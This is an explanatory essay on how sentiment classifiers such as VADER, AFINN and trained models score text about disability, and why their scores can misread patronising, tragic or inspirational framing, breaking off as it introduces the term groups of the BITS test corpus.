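# Sentiment classifiers as instruments for detecting negative framing of disability

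## What negative framing of disability is and what a sentiment score reports

Sentiment classifiers are programs that score how positive or negative a text's language is. Researchers developed early ones to sort posts on stock-market message boards and product reviews, and the tools have since become an easy way to look for prejudice in writing. Researchers usually run texts about disabled people and comparable texts about other people through the same ready-made classifier, then compare the average scores. If the texts about disabled people score lower, the researchers may report a bias against disabled people. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what counts as a negative portrayal of disability and on what the score measures.

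Framing is the way a text presents a person or condition through what it selects, stresses and implies. Two sentences can report the same fact and frame it differently. "She uses a wheelchair" and "she is wheelchair-bound" report the same fact, but the second implies that the wheelchair confines her, when in practice it lets her leave the house. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) gives "wheelchair-bound" and "suffers from" as examples of what it calls nuanced ableism, which is wording that carries negative assumptions about disability without a slur or an insult.

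Ableism means treating disabled people as lesser, or treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the norm they fail to meet. Smith and colleagues take their definition from Access Living, a disability advocacy organisation in Chicago, which traces ableism to the belief that typical abilities are superior and the assumption that disabled people need "fixing". Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, describe it as a system of discrimination and prejudice that includes open hate speech, condescending attitudes and everyday habits, such as academics calling anonymous peer review "blind". On this view, a person can write something ableist without bearing disabled people any ill will, so a tool that looks for ill will may miss it.

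### Four kinds of negative framing

Negative framing of disability comes in at least four kinds, and they differ a good deal in tone. A made-up sentence shows each one.

In the insult "Trust a cripple to hold up the whole queue," the writer uses disability to express contempt. Slurs are only one form of negative framing. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of how disabled people might filter abuse out of their social media, draws on a taxonomy of the hate that 50 disabled content creators encountered. The taxonomy also includes violent and eugenic speech, questioning people's abilities or denying them access, mocking their disability or refusing to believe in it, and treating their bodies as objects.

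A writer who says "He lost his sight at thirty, and his family has carried the burden ever since" is sorry for the man, but presents his blindness as a tragedy and him as a burden on other people. According to *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026), the media frequently portray disability as a problem, a burden or a source of tragedy.

Patronising language treats someone as less capable while sounding kind or helpful. An example is "Bless her, she filled in the whole form by herself!" If the woman is a forty-year-old accountant, the praise makes sense only on the assumption that she was likely to fail. Phutane and colleagues use a related term, infantilization, for any portrayal of disabled people as less competent, independent or autonomous because of their disability. Their category is wider because it also includes doubts about ability that don't sound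 kind.

Inspirational framing uses a disabled person's life mainly to encourage non-disabled people, as in "He has one leg and still makes it to the office, so what's your excuse?" Disability scholars call this "inspiration porn". Bombieri and colleagues object that such stories turn disabled people into symbols and hide the social obstacles they face, which in this example might include an office without a lift.

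Other researchers categorise negative framing differently. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) classes "suffers" as condescending language, though it would fit just as well under tragedy. Phutane and colleagues separate inspiration porn from "superhumanization", which credits people with extraordinary powers because of a marginalised identity, and from "ability saviorism", in which non-disabled people cast themselves as rescuers without evidence that anyone wanted to be rescued. Annotators may well need categories that fine, but the four coarser ones are enough for judging a single sentiment score.

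### Two models of disability and two ways of naming it

Some disagreements about framing come from disagreements about what disability is. The medical model treats disability as a defect in a person that treatment should correct. The social model treats it as the product of barriers that society could remove. When a wheelchair user can't get up a flight of stairs, the problem is her legs according to the medical model and the stairs according to the social model. Bombieri and colleagues give a moderate version of the social model, in which disability arises from the interaction between a person's impairment and physical, symbolic and institutional obstacles. This version allows for the fact that some impairments are painful in themselves.

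Which texts count as negatively framed depends on the model of disability used. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* draws on critical disability theory, which challenges ableist assumptions in society, and classifies as "implicitly ableist" any sentence that describes autism as an illness or disease, or that focuses on diagnosing or curing it. A paediatrician's phrase "diagnosed with autism at four" would fall into that category, but someone who accepts the medical model would read it as a statement of fact. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words cannot settle which reading is right.

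Writing that follows the social model isn't cheerful either. The sentence "The station lift has been broken for two years, and she has missed three hospital appointments because of it" is gloomy, but it fits the social model because the station is at fault.

Person-first wording ("a person with autism") puts the person before the condition so that the condition does not seem to define them. Identity-first wording ("an autistic person") treats the disability as part of who someone is, with no need to distance the person from it. Bombieri and colleagues mostly write "people with disabilities" and acknowledge that some people prefer "disabled people". Neither form is negative framing in itself, but the choice complicates sentiment measurement because the two forms can bring different words into a sentence, such as "loss" in "a person with hearing loss" but not in "a deaf person".

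### Three questions and one number

A sentiment score is a number or label for how positive or negative the language of a text is. A toxicity classifier scores how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, a measure for studying bias that captures how favourably a text presents a person or group, as distinct from the text's overall tone.

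The first of these definitions concerns language, not events. In Sheng and colleagues' instructions to annotators, "Finland won against Russia" counts as positive language, "Russia lost to Finland" counts as negative, and "Finland scored 3 goals versus Russia's 0 goals" is neither, although all three could describe the same match. Sheng and colleagues also tell annotators to judge the words regardless of whether they agree with the speaker.

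Researchers who use sentiment scores to look for bias often want to know something other than sentiment. They may be asking whether the words are unpleasant, whether the writer thinks ill of someone, or whether the text demeans someone. In a film review, the first two questions nearly always have the same answer, because a critic who calls a film horrible has a low opinion of it. In writing about disability, all three questions can have different answers. The table gives one reading of the four invented sentences and the complaint about the lift.

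| Sentence | Are the words unpleasant? | Does the writer bear the disabled person ill will? | Does it demean the disabled person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (the queue) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tragedy (lost sight) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patronising language (the form) | No | No | Yes |
| Inspirational framing (the office) | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| Complaint about the station lift | Yes | No | No |

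The middle column is debatable, because whoever wrote "bless her" wishes the woman well but has a low opinion of her abilities, and some readers would call that thinking ill of her. The other two columns are enough to show the problem. A classifier that scored the pleasantness of words perfectly would group the complaint about the lift with the insult, and the patronising remark with ordinary friendly writing. Those groupings would be correct for pleasantness, but a researcher would be wrong to use them to decide which remarks are demeaning.

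Specialists have separated these questions for some time. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, treats the writer's feelings, the reader's feelings and a text's stance for or against a particular target as different things to detect. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) notes that "sentiment" is used broadly for any expression of opinion and narrowly for whether an opinion is positive, neutral or negative.

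*What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) compares the broad use of "sentiment" to a double-barrelled survey question, which asks two things at once, so nobody can tell which one the respondent answered. Emotion and opinion both affect the score, but the score does not show how much each contributed. Burnham's example is VADER, a widely used tool that scores text using a list of rated words. Its creators named it for valence, the positive or negative value of a word, but described it as a tool for "opinion mining".

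### How loosely researchers define sentiment

This looseness is common in the research literature. *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) examined 189 peer-reviewed papers on sentiment analysis, including 60 on its applications and 62 that presented models or datasets. All 60 application papers turned sentiment into a category or a number, but only 31 explained the general framework they used and only 2 explicitly defined sentiment. Of the 62 papers on models or datasets, 18 explained the framework and 2 tried to define sentiment.

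Venkit and colleagues explain part of this through the field's history. An early project in 2001 classified stock ratings from opinions on a message board. Product reviews were easy to collect, so they shaped much of the work that followed, and in 2002 one influential paper defined sentiment as the "overall opinion towards the subject matter". By 2005 a researcher was using emoticons to represent the author's general feeling. In 2009 a team training a classifier on Twitter posts defined sentiment as a personal positive or negative "feeling or opinion", which conflates the two. The survey counts 11 different metrics across the models and datasets. It also lists eight frameworks now in use, including the writer's attitude to a topic, the positive or negative meaning of the words, and whatever rating human annotators give, so two tools that both output "negative" can be measuring different things.

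The figure of 2 in 60 is a strict count. Venkit and colleagues did not set out to cover the whole field, and about half the application papers did at least describe a framework. A missing definition is a fault in the write-up and does not prove that the scores are wrong. But without one, readers cannot check whether the scores fit the claim, which seems a serious problem when the claim is that somebody is prejudiced. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (2023), an overview of earlier reviews, reports a similar problem. In 20 of the reviews it covers, readers have to infer the meaning of sentiment from what the reviewers say they are analysing: opinions in 17 cases, emotions in 12, attitudes in 9 and feelings in 5, with some overlap. Another 11 give an uninformative definition, a circular one or none.

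A written definition helps only if the people who label the training data follow it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this did not happen with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, so the model learned a broader category than the public definition describes.

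### The classifier as suspect and as witness

Researchers who study bias can test a classifier for bias or use it to look for bias in other text. Hartmann and colleagues call these two roles the "subject of" evaluation and the "measurement tool". They sorted 223 papers that used Perspective API and placed 83 in the first group. The other 140 used it as an instrument: 50 to study online discourse, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models. Those studies will be impossible to rerun after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

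Research on disability has both tested sentiment tools and used them as instruments, sometimes with the same tool. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) tested VADER, three other sentiment tools and two toxicity classifiers by inserting disability terms into otherwise identical sentences and recording how the scores changed, a procedure known as a perturbation test. Three years later, Bombieri and colleagues used VADER as an instrument to compare posts that language models wrote in the character of disabled people with Reddit posts by disabled people.

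Researchers testing a classifier and researchers using it as an instrument interpret the same score in opposite ways. Suppose a post about a blind teacher scores lower than a post about a sighted one. A researcher testing the classifier makes sure the posts are otherwise identical and attributes the difference to the classifier, while a researcher using it as an instrument trusts the score and attributes the difference to the post. If the classifier lowers the score wherever the word "blind" occurs, the second researcher mistakes the classifier's response to that word for negative framing by the post's author.

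Three uses of sentiment classifiers matter most here. Auditors of language models have a model write about disabled and non-disabled people, then compare the scores of the texts. Students of social media score posts and comments to learn how the public talks about disability or how disabled people talk about their own lives. Researchers can also score care records, the notes that doctors, nurses and social workers keep on the people they look after, to see whether staff write about some patients more harshly than others. In *The Sentiment Problem*, Venkit and colleagues found that health and medicine was the largest of five application areas, although the work they describe there is mainly about how people react to medical situations. Care records are especially hard to score for negative framing because many of the unpleasant words in them describe what is wrong with the patient.

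## How sentiment tools turn words into a score

Researchers who score text about disability mostly use either lexicon tools or trained classifiers. A lexicon tool looks up a text's words in a list of rated words and combines the ratings under fixed rules. To build a trained classifier, developers start with texts that people have labelled positive or negative, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. Anyone with a lexicon tool's word list and rules can recalculate its scores by hand, so it is much easier to find out why a text about a blind person got a low score from a lexicon tool than from a trained classifier.

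### Where VADER's word ratings come from

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built *VADER*, a lexicon tool for social media posts. They collected more than 9,000 candidate entries from older word lists, emoticons, slang and acronyms such as "LOL". Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The workers saw each entry without a surrounding sentence, and the average of their ten ratings became its valence. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

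Hutto and Gilbert then dropped every entry with an average rating of exactly zero and every entry whose ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of how much the raters disagreed) of 2.5 or more. Just over 7,500 entries remained. According to sentibank's *VADER*, a guide to the lexicon, about 4,200 entries are negative and 3,300 are positive.

That limit allows a lot of disagreement. Suppose six raters give a word −2 and the other four give it +2. The average is −0.4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so the word stays on the list as mildly negative, although none of the ten raters rated it that way. Disability terms seem likely to split raters like this, because some people associate them with misfortune and others with identity. VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* explains that the program uses only the average, but the lexicon file also contains the ten raw ratings. A researcher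 can therefore check how much the raters agreed about a disability term before relying on its score.

The quality control may have hidden some disagreement among raters. According to sentibank, raters had to score 90% on matching known ratings during training and could earn a bonus for matching the group's average. These checks are a reasonable way to catch people who click at random, but the bonus also pays raters to guess what everyone else will answer. A rater who was proud of a disability term that most people find sad therefore had a financial reason not to say so.

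### VADER's rules for negation and emphasis

VADER starts with these ratings and then adjusts them for the surrounding words. The method is twelve years old but still easy to obtain. NLTK, a free Python toolkit for working with text, includes a version whose copyright notice runs to 2025, and Bombieri and colleagues used VADER in their 2026 study. The details below come from the NLTK version by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*.

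The program splits a text at spaces, strips punctuation from the ends of words and discards one-letter words such as "a". It gives each listed word its valence and every other word zero. It then checks the three words before each listed word for anything that should change its valence.

An intensifier such as "extremely" moves the valence 0.293 further from zero, and a word such as "marginally" moves it 0.293 closer, so "extremely good" scores 2.193 and "marginally good" scores 1.607. The 0.293 comes from experiments in which people rated sentences with and without such words. The effect shrinks slightly if the intensifier is two or three words away. The list of intensifiers includes "incredibly", "remarkably" and "unbelievably", so expressing amazement that a disabled person has done something well will usually raise the score.

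A negation multiplies the valence by −0.74. "Not good" becomes 1.9 × −0.74, or about −1.41, and "not horrible" becomes +1.85. The factor's magnitude is less than 1 because "not good" is milder than "bad", which seems right for most ordinary English. A listed word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero if the rest of the text isn't in capitals, and each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total another 0.292 away from zero.

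The program applies no other grammar rules. It ignores sentence boundaries, so a "not" at the end of one sentence can reverse a word at the start of the next. The NLTK version also wrongly scores every use of a repeated word by the context of its first appearance. In "The first bus was not good. The second bus is good and the third bus is good," the program counts all three uses of "good" as "not good", and the text gets a clearly negative score.

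Some scores labelled "VADER" don't use these rules. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, added only VADER's word list to its content analysis system. The project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* says that negation and intensifiers have no effect on the resulting scores. "Not good" therefore scores the same as "good", so researchers who report "VADER scores" need to specify which version they used.

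### "But" and "despite"

Writers often use "but" and "despite" to set a disability against an achievement, and VADER has a special rule for each word.

If a text contains "but", VADER multiplies the valence of every word before it by 0.5 and the valence of every word after it by 1.5. This makes good sense in a review, where someone who writes "the food was horrible but the service was great" is probably more pleased than annoyed.

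The same rule has an awkward effect on "She is disabled but brilliant." If "disabled" has valence *d* and "brilliant" has valence *b*, the sentence adds up to 0.5*d* + 1.5*b*. With "and" instead of "but", the sum is *d* + *b*. The "but" version is higher by half the difference between *b* and *d*, so it scores better whenever the lexicon rates "brilliant" as more pleasant than "disabled", whatever the exact values.

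In VADER, "great" has a valence of 3.1. If "disabled" contributes nothing, "She is disabled but great" adds up to 4.65 and "She is disabled and great" to 3.1. If "disabled" were worth −2, the sums would be 3.65 and 1.1. The word "but" gives the first sentence the higher score in both cases, though many readers would find that sentence more insulting, since it implies that disabled people aren't normally great.

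VADER treats "despite" as a negation, like "not", "never" and "without", so it reverses the sign of any scored word among the next three. "A horrible year" contributes −2.5, but "despite a horrible year" contributes +1.85. If a disability term has a valence of −2, putting "despite her" before it changes its contribution to +1.48. A writer who presents a disability as something to overcome can therefore get a more positive score than one who mentions it in passing.

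### From a sum to a score between −1 and 1

After these adjustments VADER adds up the valences. Call the total *S*. Because *S* has no upper limit, the program squeezes it into a range from −1 to 1 and reports the result as the compound score:

compound = *S* / √(*S*² + 15)

A text that consists only of the word "good" has *S* = 1.9 and a compound score of 0.44. The NLTK code returns only numbers, and users conventionally label a text positive at 0.05 or above, negative at −0.05 or below, and neutral in between.

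The neutral band is narrow. A compound score of 0.05 needs an *S* of only about 0.19, on a scale where "okay" scores 0.9. A single listed word therefore usually determines the label of a short text, and "neutral" mostly means that the text contained no listed words or ones that cancelled out. So if a disability term has even a slightly negative valence, an otherwise plain sentence containing it will probably count as negative.

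The formula also flattens differences between strongly worded texts, as the following values show.

| Sum of valences (*S*) | Compound score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

Raising the sum *S* from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the compound score, whereas raising it from 10 to 11 adds only about 0.01. Long texts usually contain more listed words, so their scores tend towards one end of the scale even when their tone is no stronger. For example, ten short posts with *S* = 2 each score 0.46 individually, but about 0.98 when combined into one document (assuming none contains the word "but", which would change the sum).

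This matters for anyone who compares average scores. Suppose the texts about disabled people each contain two extra words worth −2 each but otherwise match the comparison texts. In short posts, this might lower *S* from 2 to −2, and the compound score would fall from 0.46 to −0.46, a large gap of 0.92. In long documents, the same two words might lower *S* from 20 to 16. The compound score would then fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, and most researchers would report no meaningful gap.

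VADER's overall score tends to move toward the ends of its scale as a text gets longer. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids most of this problem. It also fits VADER's documentation, which describes the rules as measuring intensity in "sentence-level text". VADER also reports what share of a text is positive, negative and neutral, and those shares don't have this problem.

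Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on tweets, the kind of text they designed it for, by comparing its scores with the average judgement of 20 human raters. The correlation was 0.881, against 0.888 for an individual rater. When the task was to sort tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER got an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96, and individual raters got 0.84. These are strong results for a word list with a few rules, but they measure how closely VADER matches the average reader's impression of a tweet's tone. VADER beat individual raters at sorting in the sense that it came closer to the group's judgement than one person usually does. If most readers found a patronising tweet heartwarming, a tool that matched them perfectly would rate it as positive.

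### The AFINN word list

AFINN is a simpler lexicon tool that began in 2009 as a word list for scoring tweets about the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen (Nielsen, 2011, *A new ANEW*). Nielsen started with obscene words and a few positive ones, then gradually added words from Twitter, slang dictionaries and other lists. Nielsen alone gave each word a whole number from −5 to +5. The 2011 version has 2,477 entries, of which 1,598 are negative and 878 positive.

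One person can rate words quickly, but nobody else checks the ratings. The 2011 list gives "irresponsible", "futile" and "exasperated" a valence of +2, almost certainly by mistake, and a longer version from 2015 changes all three to −2. Nielsen recommended an older list, ANEW, for scientific work in psycholinguistics because several people had validated its ratings. Nielsen's own list excludes words with more than one common meaning, including "patient", which helps when scoring medical notes.

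To score a text with AFINN, you look up each word and add the values. Nielsen's software page, *afinn*, gives the example "This is utterly excellent!", which scores 3. All three points come from "excellent", because AFINN has no rule for intensifiers like "utterly". It has no general rule for negation either, so "She is not brave" scores +2 for "brave".

The 2015 version scores "disability" at −2, "inspiring" at +3, "brave" at +2 and "excluded" at −2.

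"Despite her disability, she is an inspiring and brave student" scores −2 + 3 + 2 = +3.

"The college excluded a student because of her disability" scores −2 − 2 = −4.

The first sentence is a typical example of inspirational framing, and the second reports discrimination against a disabled person. A researcher who treated low scores as a sign of prejudice would flag only the second writer.

The wording of a neutral description also affects its score. In the 2015 version, "a person with a disability" scores −2 and "a disabled person" scores 0, because "disabled" isn't on the list. "A student with hearing loss" scores −3 because of the word "loss", while "a deaf student" scores 0. "Blind" scores −1 and "impaired" −2, so "a visually impaired student" scores lower than "a blind student". None of these differences reflects the writer's opinion of the person described, but they could still produce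 a sentiment gap between, say, official documents that favour person-first wording and blog posts by people who call themselves disabled.

The results also change with the version of AFINN. The 2011 list has no entry for "disability", "impairment" or "impaired". With that list, the sentence about the inspiring student rises from +3 to +5, the sentence about the college rises from −4 to −2, and "a person with a disability" scores 0. The textdata package for the statistics language R provides the 2011 list, and RDocumentation's *lexicon afinn* still describes it as the newest version. Two researchers who both report using AFINN can therefore score the same texts differently, because one version counts "disability" as negative and the other omits it.

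Both versions of AFINN give the following scores to the four earlier examples of negative framing and to the complaint about the station lift.

| Sentence | Words on the list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Trust a cripple to hold up the whole queue." | trust +1 | +1 |
| "He lost his sight at thirty, and his family has carried the burden ever since." | lost −3, burden −2 | −5 |
| "Bless her, she filled in the whole form by herself!" | bless +2 | +2 |
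| "He has one leg and still makes it to the office, so what's your excuse?" | excuse −1 | −1 |
| "The station lift has been broken for two years, and she has missed three hospital appointments because of it." | broken −1, missed −2 | −3 |

The openly contemptuous sentence gets a positive score because AFINN has no entry for "cripple", so the only word it scores is the sarcastic "trust". AFINN does have an entry for "lame", which it rates at −2. The complaint about the lift gets the second-lowest score, although it demeans nobody.

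We can't tell from five invented sentences how often this happens in real text, and AFINN wasn't designed to score every sentence correctly. On 1,000 tweets, Nielsen found a correlation of 0.564 between AFINN and human ratings, so the list accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ratings. Over thousands of texts, errors unrelated to the subject will tend to cancel out, but errors from words like "disability" and "loss" won't, because those words appear much more often in texts about disabled people.

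### TextBlob

TextBlob, a Python library, also uses a word list by default, but it averages the ratings instead of adding them. Its polarity score runs from −1 to 1. "Good" has a rating of 0.7, and a negation multiplies a word's rating by −0.5, so "not good" scores −0.35. Intensifiers also change the ratings.

TextBlob averages word ratings, so its scores don't drift towards the ends of the scale as a text gets longer. But it leaves unlisted words out of the average, so if a 200-word description of someone's working day contains only one rated word, that word alone sets the score. If that word is part of the name of a condition, the score reflects only the condition's name. TextBlob also reports subjectivity, an estimate of how far a text expresses opinion, but word ratings don't show whose opinion it is.

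### What trained classifiers learned to call negative

A trained classifier splits the text into words and pieces of words, and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Several layers of calculation then adjust each piece's numbers in the light of the pieces around it. In this way "lost" in "he lost his sight" can end up with different numbers from "lost" in "he lost the match", which no plain word list can manage. The last layer produces one number for "positive" and one for "negative", and a standard formula converts the two into probabilities that add up to 1:

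probability of positive = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *z* is the "positive" number minus the "negative" number. The probability is 0.73 when *z* is 1, 0.95 when it is 3, and above 0.99 when it is 6, so these scores flatten out at the ends too. They also mean something different from VADER's. A score of 0.99 negative means that the classifier assigns a very high probability to the negative label, not that the text is extremely unpleasant. A mild but clear complaint can easily score "more negative" than a bitter and ambiguous one, so averaging these probabilities doesn't really measure how harsh the texts are on average.

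A sentiment classifier learns what counts as negative from its training examples. DistilBERT is a compact language model, and the version that many researchers use for sentiment was trained on sentences from film reviews, which people labelled by judging what the critics said about the films. Critics use disability words as insults ("a lame script", "a plot crippled by coincidence"), but they also use words like "suffering" to describe serious films they admire. A classifier can learn both patterns from reviews, but neither is much help in scoring a sentence about a real person with a disability.

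SiEBERT was trained on a wider range of text. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, describes it as a general-purpose model based on RoBERTa, a larger relative of DistilBERT, and tuned on 15 datasets of reviews and social media posts. Its "negative" label therefore reflects both customer complaints and gloomy or angry posts. That should make it less dependent on how film critics write, though it was still tuned on little official or clinical writing.

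SiEBERT also has no neutral label. One of Rickman's example records describes an 87-year-old woman with reduced mobility who cannot move about her flat independently. This is a factual description of a care need, but SiEBERT has to label it positive or negative. The film-review version of DistilBERT has the same two labels. In a comparison of disabled and non-disabled people, the group with more sentences of this kind will probably get more negative labels, even if every writer is respectful.

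Researchers can open a lexicon tool's word list and see what score it gives "disability". A trained classifier has no such entry, because what it has learned about the word is spread over millions of numbers, so researchers have to test how the word affects its output. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) did this in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* and found undesirable bias towards mentions of disability in a sentiment model and a toxicity model.

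Before testing language models for gender bias, Rickman checked whether the sentiment classifiers used to measure it were themselves affected by gender. Rickman used three trained classifiers to score social workers' original descriptions of 617 older people in London, each in a male and a female version that were otherwise the same. The DistilBERT model gave significantly different scores to the two versions, so Rickman stopped using it. Otherwise, its own response to gender would have looked like bias in the language models.

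### The regard classifier

The two classifiers that passed Rickman's check were SiEBERT and the regard classifier by Sheng and colleagues (2019). Regard sounds closer than tone to what disability researchers want to know, but the data used to train the regard classifier is a problem.

Sheng and colleagues had language models from 2019, mainly GPT-2, finish short openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for". People then labelled the finished sentences by how favourably they presented the person. The openings dealt with occupations and how much respect a person received, and they mentioned women and men, Black and white people, and gay and straight people, but not disabled people. The models wrote far less fluently than current ones.

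The regard classifier can still be used on text about disability, since calling someone a thief is unfavourable whoever they are. But its training data did not specifically train it to distinguish "she was known for her courage" as a tribute to a firefighter from the same words about a woman who uses a wheelchair and has gone to the shops. Researchers who want to use the classifier to detect that difference would have to show that it can.

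Regard and ordinary sentiment scores can also differ on the same text. Rickman had four language models summarise the records at several maximum lengths and scored the summaries with both classifiers. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.09. Summaries without a length limit scored 0.045 higher on regard and 0.084 lower on SiEBERT than summaries of at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). A researcher who used only one classifier would have concluded that longer summaries are either kinder or harsher, depending on the classifier.

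The two classifiers agreed more than that correlation would suggest on the main question, which was whether the summaries described men and women differently. Both scored the summaries by Gemma, a Google model from 2024, as more positive for women than for men. Both found a small difference in the other direction for T5, an older Google model, and neither found a significant difference for Meta's Llama 3. For BART, an older Meta model, they disagreed on the direction of the difference, although the difference on regard was borderline. So two classifiers that disagree about individual texts can still detect the same difference between groups. Rickman used counts of words and themes to work out what the differences were.

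### Asking a language model for a label

A researcher can instead give the text to a general-purpose language model and ask whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The main difference is that the researcher can define sentiment in the prompt. VADER's definition of "negative" comes from its raters in 2014, and changing it means changing the word list. With a language model, the researcher can ask separate questions about the tone of the words, the writer's attitude to the person and whether the text belittles anyone. The model can also process a whole passage at once, so it might detect that "trust" is sarcastic in the sentence about the queue.

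A prompt that asks only for "the sentiment" loses most of that advantage. The word is as ambiguous in a prompt as in a research paper, so the model's training largely determines which meaning the answer reflects. One model may reasonably label the complaint about the broken lift negative because the events are unpleasant, and another may just as reasonably label it neutral because the writer is only reporting them.

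Prompting also makes scores harder to reproduce. The same version of VADER always gives the same sentence the same score, but a language model's label can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and randomness in how the model generates text. A company can also replace the model without changing its name. Anyone who measures a sentiment gap this way needs to record the exact prompt, the model version and the date, and to run at least some texts more than once to see how often the label changes between identical runs. The flexibility of prompting doesn't show whether language models judge ableism better than the older tools do.

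## Scores that fall because a disability is mentioned

Perturbation tests work for both lexicon tools and trained classifiers because researchers need only the scores. Most of the tools researchers have tested this way since 2020 give lower scores to at least some sentences that mention a disability. How far the scores fall depends heavily on which terms the researchers chose.

### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

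Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, turned this kind of test into a standard procedure. They collected online comments containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with various well-known names, and recorded how the scores changed. The sentiment tool they tested gave "I hate Taylor Swift" a score of −0.40 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of −0.60, although the two sentences express the same feeling and should score alike.

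Researchers who study disability insert disability terms into sentences instead of names. Here, *x* is the original sentence, *xₙ* is the version with term *n*, and *f* is the tool's score. Three measures summarise the results.

ScoreSense is the average of *f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*) over all the sentences. If there are two sentences, and adding "blind" lowers one's score by 0.4 and leaves the other's unchanged, ScoreSense for "blind" is −0.2.

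ScoreDev is the standard deviation of each sentence's scores across all the terms, averaged over the sentences. It doesn't show which terms scored low, and a high score for "great" can raise it as easily as a low score for "blind".

LabelDistance measures how much the labels change. Researchers note which sentences get a particular label, such as "positive", without the term (set *A*) and with it (set *B*), then calculate

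LabelDistance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

and average over the terms. The fraction is the number of sentences with the label both times, divided by the number with it at least once. Suppose ten sentences are positive without the term, and six of those ten (and no others) are positive with it. LabelDistance is then 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The measure is easy to misread when the label is rare. If a toxicity classifier flags one sentence in a thousand before the change and a different one afterwards, LabelDistance is 1, the maximum, although only two labels changed.

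Prabhakaran and colleagues found that swapping the name in a sentence changed its sentiment score. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap between a sentence's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the source of the comments. Because sentiment scores shift with many words that should not affect them, a small fall for a disability term means little until researchers know how much other words shift the same tool's scores.

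They also warn that some swaps change the meaning. For example, "He is like Hitler" should score lower than "he is like Gandhi". The same problem arises with some disability terms. "Depression" names an unpleasant state, so there is some reason for a lower score from a tool that measures how pleasant the language is.

### Recommended and outdated phrases in real sentences

Two of the people who developed this procedure soon applied it to disability. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. They used guidance from three US organisations to sort the phrases into recommended ones, such as "a blind person" and "a person with depression", and non-recommended ones, such as "a sight-deficient person" and "an insane person". The distinction is useful because a toxicity classifier arguably should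 react to "an insane person", while a reaction to "a blind person" is much harder to defend.

The toxicity classifier was Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1. Non-recommended phrases raised the score by 0.057 on average and recommended ones by only 0.007. The increases are much larger in the examples at the start of the paper, where "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

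These results are compatible because a typical Reddit sentence contains many other words that affect its score, whereas "I am a deaf person" contains almost none. In their test with names, Prabhakaran and colleagues likewise found that toxicity scores changed most in sentences whose scores were low to begin with. So the people most affected are probably those who mention their own disability in a short, plain statement, and an average over longer sentences can hide this.

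The sentiment tool was Google's Cloud Natural Language service as it stood in 2018. Hutchinson and colleagues plotted the changes in its scores on a scale from −0.30 to 0.05 but did not print the averages. They describe a mix of desirable and undesirable changes, with many recommended phrases lowering the score.

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a possible source of these score changes in comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition to build toxicity classifiers. Annotators had labelled 21% of the 4,889 comments mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The researchers then compared the wording of comments that did and didn't mention mental illness, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in each group so that toxicity alone couldn't explain any differences. Words for conditions and treatments were more common in the comments that mentioned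 mental illness, as one would expect, but so were "homeless", "guns", "drugs" and "police".

A classifier trained on such comments could easily learn to treat "mental illness" as a sign of an unpleasant subject. Hutchinson and colleagues call this a likely explanation, but they didn't test it by training a classifier on different text. They also had too few comments about other disabilities to analyse, so the finding doesn't explain why a classifier would react to "deaf".

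### The BITS corpus

*Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) introduced the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments (BITS), a set of test sentences that anyone can run through any sentiment tool. BITS has ten templates, each with a gap for a term. Five are neutral, such as "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden", and five contain an emotional word, such as "The dinner with my ___ sibling was wonderful." *Automated Ableism*, by Venkit and colleagues, enlarged BITS to 1,920 sentences, 420 of which contain no group term and serve as the baseline.

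The 2023 version lists four groups of terms:

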